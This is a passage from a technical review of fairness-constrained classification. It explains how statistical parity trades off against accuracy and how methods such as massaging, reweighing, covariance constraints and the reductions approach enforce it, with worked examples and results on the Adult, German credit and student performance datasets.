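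If the other attributes reveal the group completely, a flexible enough classifier can reproduce the separate thresholds exactly and so match their accuracy. But Lipton and colleagues argue that such a classifier should be no less legally suspect than a rule that uses sex openly.

### Alignment between the label and the group

Menon and Williamson cover both situations with a single rule. Let η(x) be the probability that a person with attributes x has a positive label, and g(x) the probability that this person belongs to the favoured group. For statistical parity, measured as a difference, the best rule accepts the person when

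η(x) > 1/2 + k(g(x) − α)

Here k starts at zero and grows as the constraint tightens. The threshold is higher for people whose attributes are typical of the favoured group and lower for people whose attributes are typical of the other group. If x includes the group itself, g(x) is either 1 or 0, and the rule becomes the pair of thresholds above.

The loss of accuracy comes only from people whose predictions this correction reverses:

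loss = average over all people of |2η(x) − 1| if the prediction changes, and 0 if it does not

Menon and Williamson conclude that the loss of accuracy depends on how closely η and g are aligned. The loss is large when the attributes that make a positive label nearly certain also identify the favoured group, because the correction then has to overturn confident predictions. If η and g are only weakly related, the unconstrained classifier already has a small gap and needs little correction.

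They illustrate this with a population whose only attribute is a number x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. In the first case, everyone with x above 0 has a positive label and belongs to the favoured group, so the gap is 100 points and parity lowers accuracy by 50 points. In the second case, the labels stay the same, but the favoured group includes only people with x above 0.5, a quarter of the population. The gap falls to 67 points, and parity lowers accuracy by about 17 points.

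In another version, the probability of a positive label rises gradually with x, from 27% at one end to 73% at the other. If the favoured group again begins at x = 0, an unconstrained classifier makes the same predictions as in the first case, with the same gap of 100 points. But parity now lowers accuracy by only 6.2 points, because nobody's label is close to certain. Closing the first half of the gap lowers accuracy by 1.6 points and closing the second half lowers it by 4.6, so the trade-off curve bends, whereas it is straight when the labels are certain.

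A prediction gap alone is a poor guide to the loss in accuracy, because a classifier can have a very large gap that consists mostly of decisions made by narrow margins.

### A lower limit on the groups' errors

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives a limit on accuracy that applies to every classifier, whatever attributes or method it uses. Let p_w and p_b be the rates of positive labels in the two groups, and e_w and e_b the classifier's error rates in them. Each wrong prediction moves the number of people accepted in a group away from the number with positive labels by at most one, so the group's error rate is at least the absolute difference between its acceptance rate and its rate of positive labels.

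Under exact parity both groups have the same acceptance rate, say q. Wherever q lies, its distances from p_w and p_b add up to at least p_w − p_b. It follows that

e_w + e_b ≥ label gap

Under statistical parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the label gap, so at least one group must have an error rate of half that gap or more. If some prediction gap remains, the error rates must add up to at least the label gap minus the prediction gap.

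The sum counts both groups equally, regardless of size. When the same distances are weighted by each group's share of the data, the minimum overall error rate is the smaller group's share times the label gap, the same formula as for a perfect classifier. In Adult, any classifier at exact parity must be wrong about at least 6.5% of people.

This limit does not always force a real classifier to lose accuracy. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on Adult without any fairness requirement. Its error rate was about 19.5% for men and 8.0% for women, which add up to 27.5 points. The label gap in their version of the data was 19.7 points. The network was already making more errors than the limit requires, so the inequality does not rule out reaching parity with no loss of accuracy.

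When Zhao and Gordon retrained the network to hide sex, the prediction gap fell to 3.2 points and the sum rose to 29.5 points. They describe their results as consistent with the theory, which is correct, but the minimum sum at that gap is only 16.5 points, so something other than the inequality must account for the loss.

The limit is loose because it is calculated as if every mistake narrowed the gap between the groups. A classifier could meet it exactly only if it rejected no high-earning women and accepted no low-earning men. An ordinary classifier makes mistakes in both directions, and within a group they partly cancel. The mistakes that cancel lower accuracy without narrowing the gap, and the designer still has to reverse further predictions to close it.

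The inequality forces a loss of accuracy at exact parity only if the average of the two groups' error rates is below half the label gap. Average accuracy would therefore have to be above about 90% on Adult, 96% on German credit by sex, and about 97% for both subjects in the student files. The network's average on Adult was 86%, so the inequality did not force a loss there.

### The same label gap at different costs

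The loss in accuracy depends on the label gap and on how predictable the labels are within each group. It also depends on the group shares, as the two German credit comparisons show. Xian and colleagues find the exact minimum error under parity by accepting the same share of each group, highest scores first, and choosing the share that gives the fewest expected mistakes overall. When every score is 0 or 1, the extra error is again the smaller group's share times the label gap. When scores are uncertain, the extra error can be unrelated to the label gap.

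In one of their examples, everyone in one group has a positive label and everyone in the other has a 50% chance of one, so the label gap is 50 points. For people with a 50% chance, both predictions are equally likely to be right, so no rule is more accurate than accepting everybody. Accepting everybody also satisfies parity, so parity doesn't reduce accuracy here.

Another example shows that parity can reduce accuracy even without a label gap. Two groups are the same size, and a third of each has a positive label. The attributes identify those people perfectly in the first group but give no information about the label in the second. The most accurate rule accepts a third of the first group and rejects everyone in the second, because each person there has only a one in three chance of a positive label. This creates a prediction gap of 33 points. Accepting a random third of the second group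 achieves parity with the smallest loss of accuracy, which falls from 83.3% to 77.8%.

The overlap between the groups' attributes is just as important when the classifier cannot use the group itself. If the attributes contained no information about the group, g(x) would equal α for everybody. Every rule based on them would then accept both groups at the same rate, and parity would not reduce accuracy, however large the label gap. In Adult, the attributes contain a good deal of information about sex. When Žliobaitė removed sex from the inputs of the logistic regression, the prediction gap fell only from 18.3 points to 17.6.

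## How does a learning method enforce statistical parity?

A designer who wants equal acceptance rates can change the training data, constrain the training, or adjust the finished classifier's predictions. Deleting the protected attribute is simpler, but it usually leaves most of the gap between groups.

### Deleting the protected attribute

Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees on four datasets, once with the protected attribute as an input and once without it. A decision tree sorts people by a sequence of questions about their attributes.

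| Dataset | Prediction gap with the attribute | Prediction gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 points | 9.3 points |
| Adult | 16.5 points | 16.7 points |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.1 points | 38.1 points |
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.9 points | 17.9 points |

Deletion did not shrink the gap on Adult. A remaining column gives each person's family role, such as "husband" or "wife", so the tree can still tell most married men from married women. On German credit, the gap fell by 1.8 points. If the groups are defined by age, as in Kamiran and Calders's 2009 work, this amounts to three or four predictions among the 190 younger borrowers. Deletion helped much more on the Dutch census, where the task is to predict whether someone has a prestigious occupation, but a gap of almost 18 points remained.

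A designer can also delete the attributes that correlate most with the protected one. This reduces the gap but tends to reduce accuracy too, because an attribute that correlates with sex may also help predict income. On Adult, nearly all the methods Kamiran and Calders propose gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the gap than these deletions did.

### Changing the training data

Their methods remove the difference in positive-label rates between groups from the training data, then train an ordinary classifier on the result. They do not change the test data.

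"Massaging" changes labels. It turns some negative labels in the disadvantaged group into positive ones, and the same number of positive labels in the favoured group into negative ones, so the overall rate of positive labels stays the same. With n people, of whom n_w are in the favoured group and n_b in the other,

pairs to relabel = label gap × n_w × n_b / n

For the ten job applicants this is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10, or one pair. To choose the pair, the designer trains a classifier that scores every applicant. Naive Bayes gives the three rejected women scores of 40%, 2% and 2%, and the four hired men 69%, 89%, 98% and 98%. Massaging relabels the woman at 40% as hired and the man at 69% as rejected, because they are closest to the border. Three of the five people in each group are now labelled as hired.

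The same formula gives 23 pairs for German credit by age and 6.5 for the mathematics pupils. Kamiran and Calders round up, and seven pairs would leave the girls about half a point ahead.

Reweighing leaves the labels alone and gives each person a weight:

weight = share of people expected with this group and label if the two were independent / actual share

Half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were hired, so if hiring were independent of sex, 30% of the applicants would be hired women. The actual share is 20%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. The weights are 0.67 for rejected women, 0.75 for hired men and 2 for the one rejected man. With these weights, the two hired women and the four hired men each count as three people in total. On Adult, a woman with a high income would have a weight of about 2.2 and a man with a high income about 0.8.

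For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some people's records and remove others until each combination of group and label has the size expected under independence. Uniform sampling picks the records at random, while preferential sampling picks those closest to the decision boundary. Among the ten applicants, preferential sampling would duplicate the hired woman with the lower score (76%) and the rejected man (30%). It would remove the rejected woman at 40% and the hired man at 69%, the same two people whom massaging relabels.

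These methods have no parameter that controls how strictly they enforce parity. They all aim for a label gap of exactly zero in the training data, although a designer could stop massaging early and relabel fewer pairs. Removing the label gap does not guarantee a prediction gap of zero. After preferential sampling, the decision tree on Adult still had a prediction gap of 3.3 points.

The result also depends on the learning algorithm. Kamiran and Calders combined massaging with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a person's label from the k most similar people in the training data. Both the gap and the accuracy rose with k, probably because with a large k the unchanged labels outvote the few changed ones, so massaging has less effect on the predictions.

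### Constraining the average score

Other methods apply the constraint while training the classifier. This is difficult because acceptance rates change in jumps. A small adjustment to the classifier changes everybody's score slightly, but the prediction gap stays the same until somebody's score crosses the threshold. Most training algorithms make many small improvements, and the gap doesn't indicate which small adjustment would help.

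Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, therefore replace the gap with a proxy, a quantity that is easier to handle and that they expect to move with it. Their method applies to classifiers that draw a boundary between acceptance and rejection, such as logistic regression. Let d(x) be a person's distance from the boundary, positive on the side of acceptance and negative on the other. Let z be 1 for one group and 0 for the other, with average z̄. The classifier must satisfy

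−c ≤ (1/n) × sum over all people of (z − z̄) × d(x) ≤ c

The middle term is the covariance between the group and the distance. With two groups, it equals the product of the groups' shares times the difference between their average distances. Lowering c therefore brings these averages closer together, and at c = 0 they are equal. The constraint keeps the training problem convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is best only among nearby ones.

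A tolerance is measured in percentage points, but c is a limit on covariance. In some of their experiments, Zafar and colleagues set c to a fraction of the unconstrained classifier's covariance and lower that fraction from 1 to 0.

They also reverse the problem by minimising the covariance while letting the training loss rise by at most a chosen percentage. The training loss is the smooth measure of error that the algorithm minimises instead of the number of mistakes. This version is for an employer who can justify some disparity by business necessity but has to keep it as small as possible. A stricter variant limits the loss for each person separately, so the designer can prevent it from rejecting people whom the unconstrained classifier accepted. In their experiments, this variant accepted more people from both groups and was less accurate at the same ratio of acceptance rates.

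### Constraining the gap itself

Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) use no proxy in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*. They represent every choice in building a tree with variables that are 0 or 1, including which attribute to test at each branching point and which label to assign at each end point. Each training example follows one path from the top of the tree to an end point, so the number of correct predictions and the groups' acceptance rates are simple sums of such variables. A solver searches among the trees whose gap in the training data is at most δ for the one with the most correct predictions.

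This δ is a true tolerance, and Jo and colleagues varied it from 1 to 55 percentage points. Searching through combinations is slow, so they limited their trees to three levels of branching and each run to three hours. Their largest tree has 15 nodes, while an ordinary decision tree on Adult had about 5,100.

A method published by Faisal Kamiran and others in 2010 grows a decision tree step by step, then relabels its leaves until the gap is small enough. Jo and colleagues point out that it limits the signed gap rather than its absolute size, so a large gap in favour of the disadvantaged group still meets the limit.

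The reductions method, which Alekh Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018, works with almost any learning algorithm. As Jo and colleagues summarise it, the algorithm searches for a classifier together with a multiplier λ for each constraint. For statistical parity, λ can be read as a price in accuracy for each point of gap, like the λ that determines the best group thresholds. Accepting someone from the favoured group, whose share of the population is α, widens the gap and incurs a charge of λ/α. Accepting someone from the other group earns a credit of λ/(1 − α). These charges and credits turn into weights on the training examples:

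| Group | Weight if the label is positive | Weight if the label is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured group | 1 − λ/α | 1 + λ/α |
| Other group | 1 + λ/(1 − α) | 1 − λ/(1 − α) |

The weight is the penalty for a wrong prediction. If the weight is negative, the designer reverses both its sign and the label. An ordinary learning algorithm can then minimise the total penalty. If the resulting gap is above the tolerance, λ goes up and the algorithm trains again.

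For the ten applicants, the method can choose among the four imperfect hand-written rules by picking the one with the lowest penalty. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, a mistake about a hired man or a rejected woman adds 0.8 to a rule's penalty, and a mistake about a hired woman or the rejected man adds 1.2. The education rule makes one mistake, accepting the rejected man, so its penalty is 1.2. The natives rule makes two mistakes that add 0.8 each, so its penalty is 1.6, and the method picks the education rule. At λ = 0.2, the education rule's penalty rises to 1.4 and the natives rule's falls to 1.2, so the method picks the natives rule.

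The education rule has a gap of 60 points and the natives rule a gap of zero, and no value of λ selects a rule with a gap in between. To meet a tolerance of 30 points, the method can toss a coin for each applicant to decide which of the two rules to use. This gives a gap of 30 points and an expected accuracy of 85%, compared with 80% for the best single rule within that tolerance. However, the same applicant could get a different answer on a second attempt.

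### Constraining the ratio

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, require the lowest group's acceptance rate divided by the highest group's to be at least τ. Raising τ towards 1 tightens the constraint. The four-fifths rule corresponds to τ = 0.8.

Another method is designed for many fairness measures, including some that the reductions method cannot handle, such as an equal share of mistakes among the people accepted from each group. It divides the problem into easier ones, each of which keeps every group's acceptance rate within a fixed range. With a required ratio of τ = 0.8 and steps of 0.1, there are eight ranges: 0 to 12.5%, 10% to 25%, 20% to 37.5%, and so on up to 70% to 100%. The method finds the most accurate classifier for each range and keeps the best of the eight. The result can miss the required ratio slightly. Smaller steps reduce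 this error but require solving more problems.

Within each range, the best rule is much like Menon and Williamson's. It needs probabilities estimated by a model, such as naive Bayes or logistic regression, and its guarantees on accuracy and fairness weaken as those estimates get worse.

### Training once for many datasets

All of these methods require new training for each dataset, which Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) try to avoid in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained once on a very large number of tables. A bank can give it a table of past customers with their labels, along with the new customers, and the model predicts the new customers' labels without further training.

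Kenfack and colleagues trained their model on 300,000 artificial tables, picking one column at random in each as the protected attribute. One part of the network learns to predict the label, and another learns to predict the protected attribute from the network's internal representation of each person. Gradient reversal adjusts the rest of the network to make the protected attribute harder to predict from that representation. A weight controls the strength of this adjustment. Changing the weight means training another version of the model, and the researchers trained several, with weights from 0.1 to 25.

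To check whether this removed information about the protected attribute, they trained a separate classifier to predict that attribute from income data for Alabama. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, the classifier scored 0.78 on the raw data and 0.54 on the representation from the model with a weight of 25.

The prediction gap also fell, averaging 4.9 points at a weight of 0.7 and 2.1 points at a weight of 10 on 12 tasks that included Adult and German credit. TabPFNv2.5, a more accurate foundation model without fairness training, had an average gap of 9.7 points. But the weight does not set a maximum gap, so a user cannot know the gap on a new dataset without measuring it.

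### Should a classifier use the protected attribute for new people?

All of these methods use the protected attribute in training, but not all of them need it when the classifier is in use.

| Method | Setting to tighten | Protected attribute needed for a new person? |
|---|---|---|
| Massaging, reweighing, sampling | None | No |
| Covariance constraint | Limit on the covariance, c | No |
| Optimal fair trees | Tolerance on the gap, δ | Optional |
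| Reductions | Tolerance on the gap | Optional |
| Ratio constraint | Minimum ratio, τ | Optional |
| Fair foundation model | Weight on hiding the attribute | No |
| Separate group thresholds | Tolerance on the gap | Yes |

The main reason for leaving the protected attribute out of decisions is legal. Zafar and colleagues note that US law distinguishes disparate impact from disparate treatment, in which a decision depends partly on the person's protected attribute. Using sex to equalise outcomes would reduce disparate impact, but it would be disparate treatment. They cite the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* for the risk of reverse discrimination. They therefore use the attribute only in training.

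Kamiran and Calders add that it is contradictory to base decisions on an attribute when the aim is to make them independent of it. They also give a European example in which the law forbids using sex, even though it would improve accuracy. Male drivers have more accidents, but the European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that, from December 2012, insurers could no longer charge women less than men.

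Lipton and colleagues object that a classifier that uses sex only in training still treats men and women differently, as in their simulated example about hair length. They also tested this on records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a US university. The real admission rates for men and women differed by less than one percentage point, so they created a gap by relabelling 25% of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained a classifier with Zafar and colleagues' constraint.

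The constraint was intended to help women, but among the 43 applicants in the test data whose decisions it changed from admission to rejection, five were women whose other attributes resembled those of male applicants. With separate thresholds for men and women, the designer can require that no woman loses a place. Lipton and colleagues also warn that developers have a perverse incentive to add attributes that reveal people's sex, even ones unrelated to merit, because doing so can reduce the accuracy lost in achieving parity.

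The admissions experiment cannot settle whether separate thresholds are legal. Lipton and colleagues say that their legal status is debated, and that training-only methods fit the *Ricci* decision in some sense, because they resemble designing a fair test in advance. Training-only methods are also more practical for an organisation that does not know its applicants' sex or age, since it cannot apply separate thresholds.

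### Why a tight setting can leave a large gap

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, show that a classifier can satisfy a proxy constraint and still be "surprisingly unfair". A small made-up example with the covariance constraint shows why. Suppose that five men and five women have these distances from the boundary:

| Group | Distances | Average | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
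| Men | 1, 1, 1, 1, −4 | 0 | 4 of 5 |
| Women | −1, −1, −1, −1, 4 | 0 | 1 of 5 |

The averages are equal, so the covariance is zero and the classifier satisfies even the strictest setting, c = 0. But the prediction gap is 60 points, because it depends only on which side of the boundary people are on. The constraint depends on their distances from it, so one man far below the boundary cancels out four men just above it.

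Other proxies have the same weakness. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes one that counts only the distances of rejected people and sets everyone else's to zero. In the example, both groups would then average −0.8, so this constraint would not detect the gap either. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) starts with a tolerance on the prediction gap but replaces the yes-or-no decisions with smoother functions for training, so a tolerance of 5 points does not necessarily limit the gap to 5 points.

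The covariance constraint has had mixed results on real data. When Lipton and colleagues applied it to Adult at its strongest setting, the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates fell from 31% to 29%, slightly further from parity. On a dataset about customers leaving a company, the same method raised the ratio from 49% to 84%. Zafar and colleagues, however, had reached a ratio of about 100% on Adult's training data at zero covariance. Lipton and colleagues attribute the weak results to the method's approximation, but this does not explain why the two teams' results on Adult differ so much. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they have observed the link between covariance and the ratio only in experiments, and that it depends on the classifier and the dataset.

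Correlation removal, which changes the other attributes until they have no linear correlation with the protected one, can also fail. Kenfack and colleagues found that it worked best with logistic regression, which combines attributes linearly. With XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, correlation removal greatly widened the gap between men and women in the Alabama data.

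Constraining the gap directly avoids the problem with proxies. However, the limit applies only to the training data, and the gap in a small test set can easily exceed it by chance.

Kenfack and colleagues also tested the reductions method with XGBoost on their 12 tasks, at tolerances from 1 to 90 points. The average gap on test data stayed between 6.2 and 7.2 points, compared with 10.0 points without a constraint. A tolerance of 90 points should have left the gap at about 10, and the researchers do not explain why it didn't. The setting they varied may not have controlled the constraint as intended, so the test is weak evidence that the method fails. Because the measured gap can differ so much from the tolerance, a trade-off curve should plot accuracy against the gap on test data, not against the tolerance.

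## How much accuracy is lost on the Adult data as the constraint tightens?

On Adult, removing most of the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates has typically lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, roughly a sixth of the classifiers' gain over the majority baseline. The last few points of the gap are harder to close, and exact parity probably lowers accuracy by two to three points in total.

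### Measured losses

Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on nine-tenths of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times so that every person appeared in the test data once. The unconstrained tree was 86.05% accurate and had a prediction gap of 16.5 points. Preferential sampling of the training data reduced accuracy to 84.3% and the gap to 3.3 points. The 1.75-point loss in accuracy means about 850 more wrong predictions among 48,842 people.

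Žliobaitė split the data at random into equal training and test sets, then compared classifiers trained on the original labels with classifiers trained on massaged labels. The classifiers did not use sex as an input.

| Classifier and method | Accuracy before and after | Prediction gap before and after | Accuracy lost per 10 points of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, preferential sampling (Kamiran and Calders) | 86.05%, 84.3% | 16.5, 3.3 | 1.3 points |
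| Decision tree, massaging (Žliobaitė) | 85.0%, 83.5% | 17.9, 6.1 | 1.3 points |
| Logistic regression, massaging (Žliobaitė) | 84.9%, 83.5% | 17.6, 6.9 | 1.3 points |
| Naive Bayes, massaging (Žliobaitė) | 81.4%, 81.5% | 10.9, 6.8 | None |

The first three rows agree closely, although they come from two separate experiments and two kinds of classifier. Naive Bayes is the exception, with a gain of 0.1 points. That gain could be chance, but naive Bayes clearly did not lose 1.3 points per 10. It was less accurate to begin with and accepted only 14.4% of people, when 24.7% have high incomes, so accepting more women corrected some of its mistakes as well as adding new ones.

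Zafar and colleagues tightened their covariance constraint in steps and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. They describe the loss of accuracy as small, but plot it without listing the values. On Adult, their method did slightly better than one that penalises unfairness during training. Preferential sampling did worst in their comparison and never raised women's acceptance rate to 80% of men's.

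This looks inconsistent with Kamiran and Calders's result. If their tree accepted about a fifth of people, a gap of 3.3 points would mean acceptance rates of about 18% for women and 21% for men, a ratio of 0.84. The classifier probably explains the difference. Zafar and colleagues applied preferential sampling to logistic regression and a support vector machine, but Kamiran and Calders found that changing the training data works better with decision trees, which are sensitive to small changes in the examples.

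### Why the loss is smaller than Theorem 2 predicts

Theorem 2 gives the expected loss when a designer reverses predictions at random. For Kamiran and Calders's tree, with women making up 33.2% of the data, it predicts

(2 × 0.8605 − 1) × 0.332 × 13.2 points ≈ 3.1 points

With a fixed acceptance rate, the predicted loss is 4.2 points. The measured loss of 1.75 points is only 56% of the lower prediction. For Žliobaitė's logistic regression and decision tree, the theorem predicts losses of 2.4 and 2.7 points, and the measured losses are again a little under 60% of the predicted ones.

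The retrained tree lost less because the predictions it changed were mostly uncertain ones. Narrowing the gap by 13.2 points requires changing at least 4.4% of all predictions, and that minimum assumes every change is in the smaller group. The 1.75-point loss in accuracy therefore averages at most 0.40 correct predictions per change, compared with 0.72 for random reversals. Reversing predictions that are right 70% of the time would lose 0.40 per change, whereas the tree's predictions are right 86% of the time overall. Preferential sampling duplicates and removes examples near the decision boundary, so it makes sense that predictions there changed first.

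The loss can exceed the figure given by Theorem 2, however. In *Loss-Aversively Fair Classification*, Ali, Zafar and colleagues (2019) trained a logistic regression on simulated data, where it accepted 72% of one group and 31% of the other with an accuracy of 88%. A strict covariance constraint brought the acceptance rates to 52% and 51% but lowered accuracy to 72%, a loss of 16 points, slightly more than the 14 or 15 that the theorem would give. This classifier could not use group membership, and the attributes that predicted the label also revealed much about the group. On Adult, the attributes that predict the label reveal less about the group, and many predictions near the boundary can be changed with little loss of accuracy.

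### The last few points before parity

The tree with preferential sampling still had a gap of 3.3 points. It had lost 0.13 points of accuracy for each point of gap it closed. The best trade-off curve gets steeper towards parity, but its slope never exceeds the smaller group's share, which is 0.33 on Adult. Closing the remaining gap should therefore lower accuracy by another 0.4 to 1.1 points. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the loss at looser tolerances.

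| Tolerance | Accuracy lost | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5 points or more | None | 86.05% (measured) |
| 10 points | At most 0.9 points | At least 85.2% |
| 5 points | At most 1.5 points | At least 84.5% |
| 3.3 points | 1.75 points | 84.3% (measured) |
| 1 point | 2.1 to 2.5 points | 83.5% to 84.0% |
| 0 | 2.2 to 2.9 points | 83.2% to 83.9% |

Only two rows are measurements. The others are rough estimates because they assume that both measured points lie on the best trade-off curve, which is not guaranteed. By Theorem 2, reversing predictions at random to close the last 3.3 points of the gap would lower accuracy by about 0.8 points, which is within the estimated range.

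Near-exact parity is possible on Adult. When Kamiran and Calders applied preferential sampling to a nearest-neighbour classifier, its parity gap fell from 17.9 points to 0.1, even though the classifier could not use sex when making predictions. They call the loss of accuracy modest.

Jo and colleagues trained small decision trees with limits on the parity gap as tight as one point. Unlike the other methods in their comparison, theirs regularly produced gaps below 5 points on test data. On Adult, its results varied by at most 5 points in accuracy and 10 points in gap. The 5-point range doesn't isolate the accuracy lost to parity, because it also covers trees of different sizes. They also used data from only 2,700 people to train the trees, because the search was too slow for the full training data.

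Across Adult, German credit and COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending in the United States, the best complex models were on average 4.2 points more accurate than these small trees at the same gap. Requiring a tree that a person can follow may therefore reduce accuracy more than requiring parity does.

### The loss as a share of what the classifier had gained

The fall from 86.05% to 84.3% removes 18% of the tree's advantage over predicting a low income for everybody. Kamiran and Calders put the accuracy of that majority baseline at 76.3% for their data, so the unconstrained tree was 9.75 points better, and it lost 1.75 of those points. If exact parity lowers accuracy by 2.2 to 2.9 points, the tree would lose between 22% and 29% of its advantage.

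In Žliobaitė's test data, the baseline accuracy is 75.3%. Massaging cut logistic regression's margin over this baseline from 9.6 to 8.2 points, a loss of 15%. The decision tree also lost about 15% of its margin. Both classifiers kept a larger share of their margin than Kamiran and Calders's tree did, but their remaining parity gaps were also larger.

Measured this way, the loss is moderate. The majority baseline already satisfies parity, so a 100% loss would mean that the fair classifier had learned nothing useful about income.

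### Who is reclassified

A gap can close because more women get the positive prediction, because fewer men do, or both. Žliobaitė's table gives the overall acceptance rate and the gap, from which one can work out the rate for each group. With α for the share of men,

men's acceptance rate = overall rate + (1 − α) × gap

women's acceptance rate = overall rate − α × gap

Men make up 67.5% of the complete rows in Adult, which gives the following rates.

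| Classifier | Men accepted before and after massaging | Women accepted before and after massaging |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 25.8%, 24.3% | 8.2%, 17.4% |
| Decision tree | 25.4%, 24.9% | 7.5%, 18.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 17.9%, 17.6% | 7.0%, 10.8% |

With logistic regression, about three women gain a positive prediction for every man who loses one, on net, even though massaging relabels equal numbers of women and men. Massaging brings both groups to a positive rate of about 25% in the training data. The classifier's acceptance rate was already close to that for men, but 17 points below it for women.

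Many of the women newly predicted to have a high income do not have one. Only 11.4% of women in the data are labelled high-income, so a classifier that predicts a high income for 17.4% of them must be wrong about at least 6% of all women. These mistakes account for much of the lost accuracy.

Every method Zafar and colleagues tested on Adult produced changes in the same two directions. On a second dataset, about whether a bank's customers took out a term deposit, the methods closed the gap only by rejecting more people from the favoured group. That group, customers under 25 or over 60, made up less than 5% of the data. This fits the theory that changing predictions in the smaller group loses the least accuracy. On Adult, women are the smaller group and the disadvantaged one, so the changes that lose the least accuracy are mostly in their favour.

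People may object to a new system that takes something away from them, even if it treats the groups more equally. Ali and colleagues therefore require that neither group's acceptance rate fall below its current level. They draw on prospect theory, the idea from behavioural economics that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In their simulated data, parity without this requirement cut the favoured group's acceptance rate from 72% to 52%. Preventing that drop reduced accuracy considerably further at the same level of fairness.

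The requirement would probably be easier to meet on Adult, where massaging lowered men's acceptance rate by at most 1.5 points. However, the requirement protects only the group's overall rate, so some men could still lose a positive prediction while others gained one.

### How the acceptance rate affects both measures

Žliobaitė's warning about comparing classifiers with different acceptance rates applies to accuracy as well as to the gap. Žliobaitė trained one logistic regression on Adult and moved its threshold from 0 to 1, which left the scores and the ranking of people unchanged. The gap rose from zero, when the classifier accepted everybody, to a peak, then fell back to zero when it accepted nobody. Over the same range, accuracy went from 24.7% to 75.3%, with higher values in between.

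The normalised gap, which divides by the largest gap possible at the same acceptance rate, allows for this. For accuracy, Žliobaitė compares the classifier with one that accepts the same share of people at random. If π is the acceptance rate and π₀ the share of positive labels, the random classifier's accuracy is

R = π₀π + (1 − π₀)(1 − π)

and with A for the real classifier's accuracy,

normalised accuracy = (A − R) / (1 − R)

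This measure, known in statistics as Cohen's kappa, is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

The massaged logistic regression has π = 0.221, A = 0.835 and a gap of 0.069, and π₀ is 0.247. The calculation is:

- R = 0.247 × 0.221 + 0.753 × 0.779 = 0.641
- normalised accuracy = (0.835 − 0.641) / (1 − 0.641) = 0.54
- largest possible gap = 0.221 / 0.675 = 0.327
- normalised gap = 0.069 / 0.327 = 0.21

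Before massaging, the normalised accuracy was 0.57 and the normalised gap was 0.60. After massaging, the normalised gap fell by almost two-thirds, even though the acceptance rate rose from 20.1% to 22.1%, which on its own would tend to widen the gap. The improvement in fairness was therefore genuine. The classifier lost about 0.07 points of normalised accuracy for each point of normalised gap removed, whereas a perfect classifier with a fixed acceptance rate would lose 0.43.

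Massaging was less reliable at other thresholds. When Žliobaitė varied the acceptance rate, massaging often did not close the gap exactly and sometimes overshot, leaving women with the higher acceptance rate.

The acceptance rate may also explain an odd result from Legast and colleagues. They trained classifiers on Adult while raising the required ratio between the groups' acceptance rates from 0 to 1, and averaged the results over ten splits of the data. Accuracy dropped noticeably at the weakest constraint and hardly changed after that, whereas one would expect it to fall slowly at first and faster near parity. Their unconstrained classifier was already close to parity, although the label gap on Adult is almost 20 points.

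Such a classifier may have accepted very few people. The F1 results from Legast and colleagues also suggest this. The F1 score, which rewards finding people with the positive label but gives no credit for correct rejections, rose as accuracy fell. That would happen if switching on the constraint made the classifier accept many more people, some rightly but more of them wrongly. They do not report acceptance rates, so this is a guess. Even so, their curve should not count as evidence that the first step towards parity reduces accuracy the most.

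### How much of the loss comes from the data

A measured loss of accuracy could be due to the data or to a poor choice of model or method. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, separate the two by estimating the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach under a fairness constraint. They call the part due to the data "aleatoric" and the part due to the model and method "epistemic".

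They describe a classifier by the share it accepts of each of four groups: high-income men, low-income men, high-income women and low-income women. These shares determine its accuracy and its gap. Not every combination is achievable. If the attributes contained no information about income or sex, for instance, all four shares would have to be equal. The algorithm finds the most accurate combination within the tolerance and checks whether any classifier could produce it. If not, it adds a condition that excludes this combination and searches again. After up to 20 rounds, the result is an upper limit on accuracy. Existing methods provide a lower limit, because they produce actual classifiers.

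On Adult, the reductions method and another that adjusts a finished classifier's scores both came close to the estimated maximum. Wang and colleagues conclude that testing more methods on such datasets would gain little.

Their curve for Adult is for equalized odds, so it does not give the accuracy lost under statistical parity. It also applies only to the six attributes they used, with age and working hours grouped into bands, and they trained and tested on the same people to eliminate sampling error. The nearest equivalent for statistical parity is the curve Sharma and colleagues estimated in 2026 from logistic-regression scores.

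Researchers still test new methods on Adult. In *FairContrast*, Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to give similar people similar internal representations. They pair each high-income man with a randomly chosen high-income woman, and everyone else with someone of the same sex and income class. They report much less bias with minimal loss of accuracy on the datasets they tested.

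A small loss of accuracy is less surprising here than under a parity constraint, because both people in each pair have the same label, so the network is never trained to contradict the data. Even if it predicted every label correctly, the gap between men and women would be almost 20 points. The paper's theory is also weaker than it appears. Tayebi and colleagues state that their training penalises information about sex, but their derivation gives that information a positive weight. Pairing men with women reduces this weight but does not turn it into a penalty.

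## How much accuracy is lost on the German credit and student performance data?

On the German credit data, removing the gap between groups probably lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, perhaps two. On the student performance data, the loss is at most about three points and may be close to zero. These figures are theoretical estimates. Experiments on the two datasets mostly show little or no loss, but their test sets are so small that they could easily miss a loss of one or two points.

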